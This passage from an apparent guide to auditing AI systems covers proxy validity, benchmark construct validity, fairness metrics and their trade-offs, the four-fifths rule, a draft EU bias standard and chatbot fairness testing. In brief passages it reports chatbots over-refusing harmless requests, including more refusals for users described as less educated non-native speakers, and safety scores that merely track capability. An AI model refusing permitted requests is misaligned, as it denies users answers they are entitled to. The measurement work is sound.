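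Several simpler checks would have missed this. An auditor who took cost as the outcome would have found little wrong, since the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025). Comparing selection rates could have misled the auditor, because Black patients were about 12% of the sample but about 18% of those selected, so the algorithm might have seemed to favour them. Jacobs and Wallach treat the 18% as a warning sign, but it looks low only to someone who knows how much sicker the Black patients were. Comparing average costs would not have shown this, since Black patients cost 12% more per year than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) but had 58% more active chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20).

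Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that remedying the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Their abstract links this figure to removing the disparity, not to a specific fix, so an auditor should not quote it as the effect of predicting illness instead of cost. That change does help, however, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which revisits the case, reports that Obermeyer and colleagues also showed that a more direct measure of medical need makes the selection both more accurate and more equitable.

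The number of chronic conditions is itself an indicator, and it has a related weakness. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, in which case the true gap in health would be larger than the measured one. The researchers therefore also used laboratory results and vital signs, which show how severe an illness is, and found more signs of uncontrolled illness among Black patients with the same score.

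Few auditors can obtain scores and medical records for almost 50,000 people, but a smaller sample may be enough to compare possible targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the same problem, using 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White. The method compared three targets (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions), and the study reports that the sample was large enough to identify the least biased one. The auditor still has to think of a better target and collect data on it.

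### What AI benchmarks measure

Many AI audits take their indicators from benchmarks, which are published sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how benchmark makers justify their tests. The review started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search, screening by a language model and a manual check left 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then answered 21 questions about each paper.

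| What the benchmark papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks for similar qualities | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

Of the definitions that were given, 47.8% were contested ("harmlessness" is a typical example), so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues also describe how a convenient source of questions can limit coverage. The American mathematics exam AIME, for example, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles large numbers.

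The percentages are approximate, because the experts often disagreed. Two experts reviewed each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52. That is below even Caban's minimum for exploratory work, although Caban's limits apply to a slightly different statistic. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. It measures how well researchers justified their benchmarks, and a poorly justified benchmark may still be valid.

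Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested agreement and distinctness in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with one of 11 concepts, based on what its makers said it measured. Seventeen benchmarks concerned capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 concerned safety, including bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models more similarly than benchmarks that measure different things. The researchers dropped four benchmarks that barely distinguished between models and four whose results depended too much on the format of the answers, which left 48.

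The safety benchmarks often failed the test of agreement. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many pairs of benchmarks with the same label had correlations near or below zero, so a model that did well on one could do badly on another. The capability benchmarks agreed with one another but were not distinct, since rankings for reasoning were about as similar to rankings for knowledge as to other rankings for reasoning.

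The scoring method explained part of the pattern. Many benchmarks use a second language model to grade the replies. A shared scoring format predicted the similarity of two benchmarks' rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When the researchers grouped scoring formats only by whether a language model was the judge, a shared concept no longer predicted greater similarity. If an auditor uses one model-graded safety test to confirm another, agreement between the two may therefore reflect the judge's preferences.

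Desai and colleagues also examined individual benchmarks. A question in BBQ, a test of social bias, might describe Maria and John going to the gym together and ask which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason poorly. The researchers subtracted BBQ's average correlation with other bias benchmarks from its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks and got 0.15, with a 95% confidence range from 0.07 to 0.23. BBQ's accuracy score therefore behaves more like a measure of reasoning than of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. By contrast, OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, fitted its own label much better than any alternative.

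Safety may consist of several largely unrelated qualities, and good tests of different qualities would then disagree, so these results do not show that the safety benchmarks are badly made. The concept labels were also broad, partly because many benchmark makers describe their aims vaguely. The study covered only single-message tests with automatic scoring. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so they probably don't depend on one generation of models.

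### Safety scores that track capability

In 2024, Ren and others found that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score does. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capability as progress in safety. Desai and colleagues, using a larger set of concepts, found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. Refusal benchmarks were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, a problem that is specific to safety tests and has its own remedies.

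An auditor can check whether a safety benchmark predicts anything beyond general capability by adding a capability test to the comparison. Suppose that, across many models, the benchmark has a correlation of 0.6 with the share of harmless conversations in real use and 0.8 with general capability. Capability has a correlation of 0.75 with the share of harmless conversations. Since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, capability accounts for the whole relationship between the benchmark and harmless conversations, and the benchmark adds nothing to the capability test's prediction.

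The benchmark would still be somewhat useful for predicting harm. More capable models may cause less harm, for example because they better understand what a distressed user is asking. But a developer could not cite a rising score as evidence that its safety training works.

### Estimating the abilities behind the scores

Latent-factor models extend this idea to many tests at once. They treat each score as a mixture of a few hidden abilities, or factors, plus error. For a bias benchmark, the result might be

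score = 0.7 × reasoning + 0.2 × fairness + error

The weights 0.7 and 0.2 are called loadings. A statistician has only the scores, and looks for the loadings and abilities that best reproduce the correlations between them. The equation for all the tests is x = Lf + e, where x contains a model's scores, L the loadings, f the model's abilities and e the errors. A bias benchmark fails the test of distinctness if it has a large loading on the same factor as the reasoning tests and a small one on the factor it should measure. Burnell and others found this result for BBQ in 2023 in a sample of 29 models.

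*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied the approach to 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Larger models scored higher on this factor, so Kearns regards it as largely a stand-in for size rather than a separate ability.

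Kearns then revised the statistical model so that abilities could depend directly on the tested model's size and scores rose along an S-shaped curve as ability increased, since scores can't fall below the level of guessing or exceed 100%. This version had three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. One was most important for simple tasks such as counting objects, another for tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the third for keeping track of several steps.

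Kearns says that including size showed the dominant factor to be an illusion. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but not size divided the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to account for most of the change. Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict results on a set of tasks the model had not seen. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single set of tasks.

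An auditor can't yet use this approach to certify a safety indicator. Kearns tested no safety benchmarks, and all the tasks were multiple choice. The approach finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together, and a person then names each group, so a group named "fairness" would need the same checks as any other indicator. It also needs results from many models, but an auditor usually has only one product to test. It is more useful earlier, when choosing which benchmarks to include.

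### When the validity test is wrong

A validity test is itself a measurement and can contain errors. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented several in their own work in *Auditing the Audit*. They tested five safety benchmarks on two small open models by editing the questions. Some edits changed only the surface, such as the labels of the answer options, and should not have affected the score. Others changed something central to what the benchmark measures, for instance by turning a true statement into a false one. The researchers divided the average score change from the central edits by the larger of the average changes from two kinds of surface edit. A ratio above 1 meant that the central edits changed the score more, on average, than either kind of surface edit.

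On two of the benchmarks, none of the edits to the answer labels reached the scoring program, because the researchers had updated the file that displayed the questions and the scoring program built its questions in another file. A check of the first file suggested that nearly all the edits had worked. An error like this can make a benchmark look excellent. If the central edits change the score by 0.13 and the surface edits would have changed it by 0.10, the true ratio of the two effects is 1.3. If the surface edits don't reach the scoring program, their measured effect is zero, so the formula substitutes a minimum of 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero and gives a ratio of 13.

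Another error arose when a program extracted the models' answers from free text. For one model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the program could read only 44% of the answers and counted the rest as wrong. Some edits changed the style of the replies, which changed how many the program could read, so the audit partly measured the program's ability to read them. On a benchmark about stereotypes, the software had marked the stereotypical sentence as the correct choice, so an accuracy of 99% meant that the model almost always chose the stereotype, though it looked like near-perfect fairness. The researchers also introduced a new error while repairing an old one, and noticed it only when they inspected the probabilities behind the scores.

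The ratio itself was unsuitable for BBQ, where the central edits swap one demographic group for another. A fair model should give the same answer after the swap, so its score doesn't change, the ratio is zero, and the benchmark appears to have failed. One of the two models did show no change, but it answered only 34% of the questions correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing among three options. It may therefore have been either fair or unable to do the task.

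Li and colleagues set six conditions for calling a result confirmatory. Two of these were still only proposals when they ran the study: stating whether a benchmark's score should change or stay the same after the central edits, and testing every repair. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could therefore be confirmatory, so the lack of confirmatory results is not evidence about whether the benchmarks are valid. They classified three combinations as having a method that did not fit the benchmark, three as having an unvalidated scoring program, and two as failing a numerical check. The last two passed every check in use and counted as exploratory.

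The study tested only two models on 200 questions per benchmark, too few to show how common such errors are. It does show that they can leave the final numbers looking normal, so Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a record of every fault they found and its effect on the results. Auditors can also test their procedure on a dummy system whose correct score they know. Caban cites a test of AI agents on airline bookings in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

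## Choosing indicators of fairness

Researchers have proposed many metrics for comparing how a system treats different groups, so an auditor rarely has to invent one. But the common metrics can give conflicting results for the same system. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls for a shared definition of fairness before the audit begins.

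An example adapted from *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) shows the disagreement. An employer uses a tool to screen CVs from 100 applicants who wear blue shoes and 100 who wear red shoes. In the blue group, 50 are qualified, and in the red group, 20 are. Employers have discriminated against people in red shoes, so few of them appear among the successful hires the tool learned from. In each group, the tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

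| | Blue group | Red group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Correct recommendations | 40 | 16 |
| Mistaken recommendations | 5 | 8 |
| All recommendations | 45 | 24 |

### Four metrics and the ideas behind them

Four common metrics use these counts, and each expresses a different idea of fairness.

| Metric | Formula | Blue | Red | What equality would mean |
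|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Recommendations / applicants | 45% | 24% | Each group gets the same share of opportunities |
| True-positive rate | Correct recommendations / qualified applicants | 80% | 80% | Qualified people have the same chance, whatever their group |
| False-positive rate | Mistaken recommendations / unqualified applicants | 10% | 10% | Unqualified people have the same chance of a mistaken recommendation |
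| Precision | Correct recommendations / all recommendations | 89% | 67% | A recommendation is equally reliable for everyone |

The tool has equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups, but unequal selection rates and precision. It therefore passes two fairness tests and fails two, and both its developer and a critic could truthfully report only the results that support their case.

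Equal selection rates are a suitable metric when an audit's objective concerns how an opportunity is shared out, especially when nobody needs to qualify for it, as with job advertisements. Napolitano reports that the campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers in France to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, though the advertisers had not targeted either sex. France's equalities regulator found the system discriminatory in October 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. That defence relies on a different idea of fairness, in which predicted interest justifies unequal exposure.

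Selection rates are also practical because an auditor can calculate them without knowing who is qualified. For the same reason, they don't measure whether the tool chose well. If it recommended 45 red-shoe applicants at random, selection rates would be equal, but only about nine of the 45 would be qualified.

When the main harm is overlooking someone who deserves to be chosen, the true-positive rate is the better indicator. It suits most hiring tools, as well as medical tests used to decide who gets treatment. But it depends on a reliable record of who is qualified, and an employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose 30 applicants in the red group are qualified, but prejudiced managers recorded only 20 of them as qualified. The tool recommends 16 of those 20. It treats the other ten like unqualified applicants and recommends one. An audit based on the managers'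 records finds a true-positive rate of 80% in both the red and blue groups, and so reports no gap. In fact, the tool recommended only 17 of the 30 qualified red applicants, or 57%, compared with 80% of the qualified blue applicants.

Equal false-positive rates matter most when a positive result harms the person who gets it. If a welfare agency uses a model to choose people for fraud investigations, innocent people in one group should not face a higher risk of investigation than those in another. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp make the same kind of argument about bank loans, because they regard a loan that the borrower can't repay as the most harmful error. In hiring, a mistaken recommendation takes some of the employer's time and gives the applicant an interview, so a gap in false-positive rates is usually less serious.

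Precision matters when people act on the tool's output. One in three recommended red-shoe applicants is unqualified, compared with one in nine in the blue group. A recruiter who notices this may start to discount recommendations for the red group, including the 16 correct ones. But a tool can have equal precision for both groups and still miss many qualified candidates. If it recommended only nine people from the red group, eight of them qualified, precision would be 89% in both groups. It would then have found 40% of the qualified red-shoe applicants and 80% of the qualified blue-shoe applicants.

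Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, the counterpart of equal precision is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that in every group about 70% of the people with a score of 70% have the predicted property. Obermeyer and colleagues made a similar comparison when they checked whether Black and White patients with the same risk score were equally ill.

The auditor also has to decide which groups to compare, and a poor choice can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool screens 50 younger women, 50 older women, 50 younger men and 50 older men. It recommends 20 of the younger men, 20 of the older women and five from each of the other two groups. Men and women have the same selection rate, 25%, and so do younger and older applicants. But the tool recommends 40% of younger men and only 10% of older men.

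### The selection ratio and the four-fifths rule

Auditors often compare selection rates by dividing the lower rate by the higher one. In the hiring example, the selection ratio is 24% / 45% = 0.53. The best-known threshold for this ratio comes from the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines' "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure puts a group at a substantial disadvantage.

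The 0.8 threshold is a rule of thumb. The guidelines allow a smaller difference to count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one not to count if it is based on very few people. If an employer hires two of ten men and one of ten women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.5, but hiring one more woman would make it 1. An employer that selects 50% of 100,000 men and 41% of 100,000 women has a ratio of 0.82 and passes, although 9,000 fewer women than men are selected.

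The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a benefits agency approves 99% of claims from one group and 95% from another, the second group's approval rate is 0.96 times the first's, but its refusal rate is five times as high. Someone who depends on the benefit would probably care more about the difference in refusals, so the auditor should report the rates as well as the ratio.

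A more accurate tool can have a worse ratio. If the hiring tool made no mistakes, it would recommend 50 blue-shoe and 20 red-shoe applicants, and the ratio would fall from 0.53 to 0.4. A tool that chose at random would have an expected ratio of about 1. To reach 0.8 without changing its treatment of the blue group, the existing tool would have to recommend 12 more red-shoe applicants. At least eight of those would be unqualified, because the tool missed only four qualified ones. It could also reach 0.8 by cutting its blue-shoe recommendations from 45 to 30, but then at least ten qualified applicants would lose their recommendation and no red-shoe applicant would gain one.

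A low ratio is therefore a reason to investigate the cause. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), frames the legal question as whether a screening device measures what the job requires. This is a question of construct validity. If "qualified" means "resembles the people we hired before", the difference between 50 and 20 may result from the same discrimination the audit is meant to detect.

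The guidelines may soon be rescinded. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US government, concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The Justice Department stated that the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. The government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring regulations on July 31. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the official agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, effective January 2027.

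Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that rescinding the guidelines would not end disparate-impact claims, which concern neutral-looking policies that disproportionately harm a protected group. Title VII itself provides for these claims. An auditor can still report the selection ratio, as New York City's law on hiring tools requires, but should justify any threshold and not present 0.8 as proof of legality.

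### Why the tests conflict

The conflict between the four metrics follows from arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. Out of N applicants, the tool makes

p × true-positive rate × N correct recommendations

and

(1 − p) × false-positive rate × N mistaken ones.

Precision is the number of correct recommendations divided by the total. The ratio of mistaken to correct recommendations is therefore (1 − precision) / precision, and also (1 − p) × false-positive rate / (p × true-positive rate). Setting these two expressions equal and rearranging gives

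false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true-positive rate

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1 for the blue group and 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1 for the red group. Because the first factor is four times as large in the blue group, the false-positive rates can't match if the other two factors are both equal across the groups. If the developer raised precision in the red group to 89% and kept the true-positive rate at 80%, that group's false-positive rate would fall to 2.5%. An unqualified applicant in blue shoes would then be four times as likely to get a recommendation as one in red shoes.

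Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) explains a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as White defendants. The program's maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims can be true because the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differed. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, an imperfect tool with equal precision for both groups can't also have equal false-positive and true-positive rates.

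The conflict disappears in two cases. One is when the base rates are the same, because the first factor in the equation is then the same for both groups. The other is when the tool never recommends an unqualified applicant. Suppose it recommends 25 blue-shoe and ten red-shoe applicants, all of them qualified. In both groups, precision is 100%, the false-positive rate is zero and the true-positive rate is 50%, meaning that the tool misses half of the qualified applicants. The selection ratio is still only 0.4.

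In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

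The proof is short. In a calibrated system, the average score in a group equals its base rate. Call the average score of qualified people y and that of unqualified people x. Then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, and so

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If qualified people have an average score of 0.8 in both groups, unqualified people must average 0.2 in the blue group and 0.05 in the red group. With unequal base rates, the unqualified averages can match only if the qualified average is 1. Every qualified person then scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0, which is perfect prediction. This exception is narrower than Chouldechova's because a score also has to describe the people whom the tool does not recommend. In the example with no mistaken recommendations, 25 of the remaining 75 blue-shoe applicants and 10 of the remaining 90 red-shoe applicants are qualified, so their calibrated scores would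 be 33% and 11%.

Equal selection rates cause a separate conflict. If two groups have the same true-positive and false-positive rates, the gap between their selection rates is

(difference in base rates) × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the hiring example, this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 21 percentage points. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or the tool recommends qualified and unqualified people equally often, in which case the tool is useless.

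These results concern exact equality, and the conflict may be minor when base rates are close. If 48 of the red group were qualified instead of 20, the same tool would have a precision of 88% in that group and a selection ratio of 0.97. An auditor who allowed gaps of up to five percentage points would pass it on all four metrics. So it helps to compare base rates first. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes a technical report from the European standards organisation ETSI that includes such a comparison among its metrics for data quality. In a US census dataset, about 31% of men and 11% of women were labelled "high earner", a gap that counts as a warning sign of bias in the ETSI report. The labels may accurately record unequal pay, so the gap doesn't prove that the data are wrong. But a tool trained to predict these labels with equal precision and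 equal true-positive rates for both groups would have a false-positive rate about 3.6 times as high for men as for women.

The impossibility results take the labels as given and provide no reason to prefer one metric to another. They also don't show that every gap between groups is unavoidable. If a tool found 80% of qualified blue-shoe applicants and 50% of qualified red-shoe applicants, the difference in base rates would not have made that disparity necessary.

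### Tolerances and small samples

Since exact equality is rare even in a fair system, the auditor needs to set a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap. It should depend on the harm the gap would cause. If 1,000 qualified red-shoe applicants apply each year, a gap of five points in true-positive rates means 50 of them miss a recommendation they would have got in blue shoes. An employer might accept that gap in a first screening if applicants have a second route to an interview, but a hospital should not accept it in a test that detects cancer. The auditor should set the tolerance, like any other threshold, before testing the model.

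Many audits ask only whether a gap is statistically significant. If it isn't, the auditor reports that there is "no evidence of disparity", which readers may take to mean that the groups fare equally well. But a small sample can miss a large gap. In the hiring example, the observed gap in true-positive rates is zero, based on 50 qualified people in one group and 20 in the other. The usual formula for the 95% confidence range gives

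1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/20) ≈ 0.21

The true gap could therefore be as large as 21 points in either direction. An audit can show that a gap is small only if the whole range fits within the tolerance. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. The table gives the results for all four metrics, with a tolerance of five points. The ranges are approximate because the samples are small.

| Metric | Observed gap (blue minus red) | 95% confidence range | Result |
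|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 21 points | 8 to 34 | Gap is too large |
| True-positive rate | 0 points | −21 to 21 | Inconclusive |
| False-positive rate | 0 points | −11 to 11 | Inconclusive |
| Precision | 22 points | 1 to 43 | Inconclusive |

The tool seemed to pass two tests and fail two, but the data are conclusive for only one of the four. Even that conclusion depends on whether the metric is a difference or a ratio. The range for the selection ratio runs from about 0.35 to just over 0.80, so the auditor can show that the gap in selection rates exceeds five percentage points but narrowly cannot show that the ratio is below four-fifths.

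The auditor would need about 492 qualified people in each group to narrow the range for the gap in true-positive rates to ±5 points. Only one in five red-shoe applicants is qualified, so that group would need about 2,460 applicants. Even with samples this large, the model would rarely pass the test, because any observed gap other than zero would push one end of the range past five points. For an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is zero, the auditor needs about 1,345 qualified people per group, which means about 6,700 red-shoe applicants.

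Few employers have enough data to measure a gap between groups precisely. A vendor that sells the same tool to many employers can pool their data, though the average may hide a large gap at one of them. The auditor can also submit matched CVs that differ only in a sign of group membership, or accept a wider tolerance and explain why. If none of this is possible, the auditor can only report that the result is inconclusive.

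Comparing many groups also makes it more likely that an auditor will find a gap by chance. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons and no real gap exists, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. An auditor who names the main comparisons in advance can treat the others as leads for further study.

### The draft European standard on bias

A draft European standard, prEN 18283, would make some of these steps a formal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are developing it. Their *European standards supporting the AI Act* says the standard responds to a formal request from the European Commission and is intended to help organisations meet the Act's rules on data governance. *Standardised bias?* notes that an earlier European document on bias, based on a 2024 international text, was only a technical specification.

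According to Napolitano, the draft acknowledges that a system can't optimise all bias metrics at once and gives four tasks to providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market.

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the categories in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age.
2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice.
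3. Fix the tolerances for error before testing.
4. Record all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

The bias profile resembles the fairness rows of a trace table. For the hiring tool, one entry might list the risk that the tool overlooks qualified red-shoe applicants, with a tolerance of five points for the gap in true-positive rates. That metric fits because a missed recommendation is the main harm. A second entry could list the risk that recruiters learn to distrust recommendations for the red group, with precision as the metric. Because the groups' base rates differ, the tool cannot close both gaps without making its false-positive rates unequal, so the provider would have to explain which risk takes priority.

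Napolitano also reports that the draft places the burden of proof on the provider, who has to show through testing that a system is acceptable. If the final text keeps this rule, a non-significant result from a small sample should not be enough. The hiring tool's observed gap in true-positive rates was zero, but with a range of ±21 points, this result would not show that the actual gap is below five points.

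The draft requires tests of the data and of the system's output but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. Suppose recruiters hire 20 of the 45 recommended blue-shoe applicants and six of the 24 recommended red-shoe applicants. The selection ratio is 0.53 for the tool's recommendations and 0.3 for hiring. A provider could meet the mandatory requirements without calculating the hiring ratio.

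Providers keep considerable freedom to define fairness. According to the project page of DIN, the German standards body, the standard's scope includes bias that the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) have themselves specified as unwanted. Napolitano's main criticism is that the people affected have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider chose or what gap it considers acceptable, because the bias profile stays between the provider and the authorities. Most providers of high-risk systems for employment, credit, education and welfare also assess their own compliance. A written justification makes it harder for providers to choose a metric arbitrarily, but outsiders can't challenge it without seeing it.

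The standard is not final. CEN and CENELEC circulated a working draft in March 2026 and opened a draft for public comment in October, and DIN lists the English version as a draft standard dated November 2026. The next steps may be quick, because CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to allow draft AI standards to be published without a formal vote if the vote at the public-comment stage is positive, according to a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025). On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An auditor can already use the draft's four tasks as a checklist, but should not describe a system as compliant with the standard.

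### Fairness in chatbots

A chatbot doesn't select anyone, so the auditor has to decide what counts as a good or bad result for a user. An obvious indicator is the share of replies to each group that are adequate, correct or free of condescension. Each group's refusal rate is another, but total refusal rates can mislead for the same reason as selection rates.

Suppose younger and older users each send a chatbot 1,000 messages, of which 150 from younger users and 50 from older users are harmful requests. The chatbot refuses 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, whoever sends them. It therefore refuses 152 messages from younger users and 64 from older users. If refusal counts as the positive result, the two groups have equal true-positive and false-positive rates but different selection rates. Refusals of harmless requests are usually the best indicator of unfair treatment, because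 they deny users answers they should have received.

The second difference from hiring is that a chatbot often has no record of a user's group. It may respond to clues such as a name, a dialect or a remark about the user's job. An auditor can test this by sending the same message twice and changing only the clue. This paired design removes differences in what people ask and gives more precise results. For example, an auditor could send each of 1,000 harmless questions once in standard English and once with a second-language writer's typical errors.

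| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Chatbot refuses both versions | 60 |
| Chatbot refuses only the second-language version | 30 |
| Chatbot refuses only the standard version | 10 |
| Chatbot answers both versions | 900 |

The refusal rates are 9% and 7%. If these had come from separate sets of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about −0.4 to 4.4 percentage points, and the auditor could not rule out chance. With pairs, only the 40 questions with different results matter, and the interval narrows to 0.8–3.2 points. Chatbots can answer the same message differently each time, so the auditor should also send some identical pairs to measure how often the result changes with no clue.

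Researchers have used this design with weaker and stronger clues about who the user is. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compared ChatGPT's replies to the same requests from users with different names, using a language model to look for patterns. It found no difference in overall quality by the gender, race or ethnicity that a name suggested, and classed fewer than 1% of the name-based differences as harmful stereotypes. Stronger clues had larger effects in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which placed short user biographies before questions about science and common misconceptions. One of the three models tested, Claude 3 Opus, refused nearly 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated person who was not a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

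Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced, but later work found similar problems in medicine. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that described the patient differently, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. Models recommended advanced scans such as MRI more often for patients described as high-income. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate.

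The comparison with doctors matters because a paired test shows only that two replies differ. The richer patient may have had an unnecessary scan, or the poorer patient may have missed a necessary one. Without an independent standard, a developer could close the gap by making the better reply worse. Some differences are also appropriate, such as explaining a diagnosis in simpler words to someone who has asked for plain English.

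A paired test can show whether the chatbot reacts to the way someone writes, but it misses other differences between groups. People who write in a second language may ask about different problems, give less background or abandon a conversation sooner, and an auditor can't reproduce this by changing the spelling of a question. The trace table for the teenage chatbot therefore uses 500 real messages from each group to show how well each is served in practice.

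The trace table's fairness threshold of at least 95% adequate replies in each group also needs a confidence range. If the counsellors rate 95% of the 500 replies to second-language writers as adequate, the true share could be from about 93% to 97%, so the result is inconclusive. If the auditor instead defines fairness as equality and allows a gap of five points, adequacy rates of 99% for fluent writers and 95% for second-language writers would also be inconclusive, because the true gap could be from about 2 to 6 points.

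The raters can introduce bias as well. A language model used as a judge may mark down replies in a dialect, for example, and the auditor could then mistake the judge's bias for unfairness in the chatbot, or miss unfairness that the two models share. Before relying on a judge, the auditor should have people from each group rate a sample of the same replies and check whether the judge's error rates are equal across groups. The choice of metric matters here too, because a judge can agree with the human raters equally often in two groups but wrongly accept poor replies more often for one of them, and the audit will then overstate how well that group is served.

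## Choosing indicators of user safety

A system can treat every group equally and still give them all dangerous advice, so a safety auditor has to estimate how much harm the system does overall. Safety tests of chatbots commonly report one of four indicators.

| Indicator | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | The share of test requests that the model declines | Whether the refusal helped the user, and how dangerous the other answers were |
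| Attack success rate | The share of attempts to trick the model that get a harmful answer | How often real users try such tricks, and harm to users who try none |
| Toxicity score | How insulting, hateful or obscene a program judges the wording to be | Harmful advice in polite words |
| Severity rating | How bad a reply is, for example from 0 to 3 | How often such replies occur and, usually, how much worse a 3 is than a 1 |

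Toxicity scores depend on wording. A reply from the teenage chatbot that warmly congratulates a fifteen-year-old on having eaten nothing since yesterday may score close to zero, while one that repeats a bully's insult to discuss it may score high. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that a fall in a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily halve the harm to users, because the relation between the score and real outcomes is usually unknown.

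Severity ratings have a similar problem. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 3, chatbot A gives ten replies rated 1 and chatbot B gives two rated 3. If the four levels are weighted 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, A does more harm, with a total of 3.3 against B's 2. If they are weighted 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, B does more harm, because A's total falls to 1. The auditor therefore has to justify the distances between the levels as well as their order.

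### One name for several measurements

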